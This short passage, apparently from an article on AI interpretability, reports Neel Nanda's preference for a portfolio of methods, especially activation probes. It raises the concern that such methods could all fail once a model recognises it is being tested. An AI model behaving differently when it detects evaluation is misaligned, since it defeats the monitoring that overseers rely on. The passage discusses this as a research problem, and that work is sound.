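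Developers can settle for less than certainty. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. He now favours probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, because they work even though they are boring. But if all the methods stop working once a model recognises that it is in a test, the portfolio adds less confidence than the number of methods suggests.
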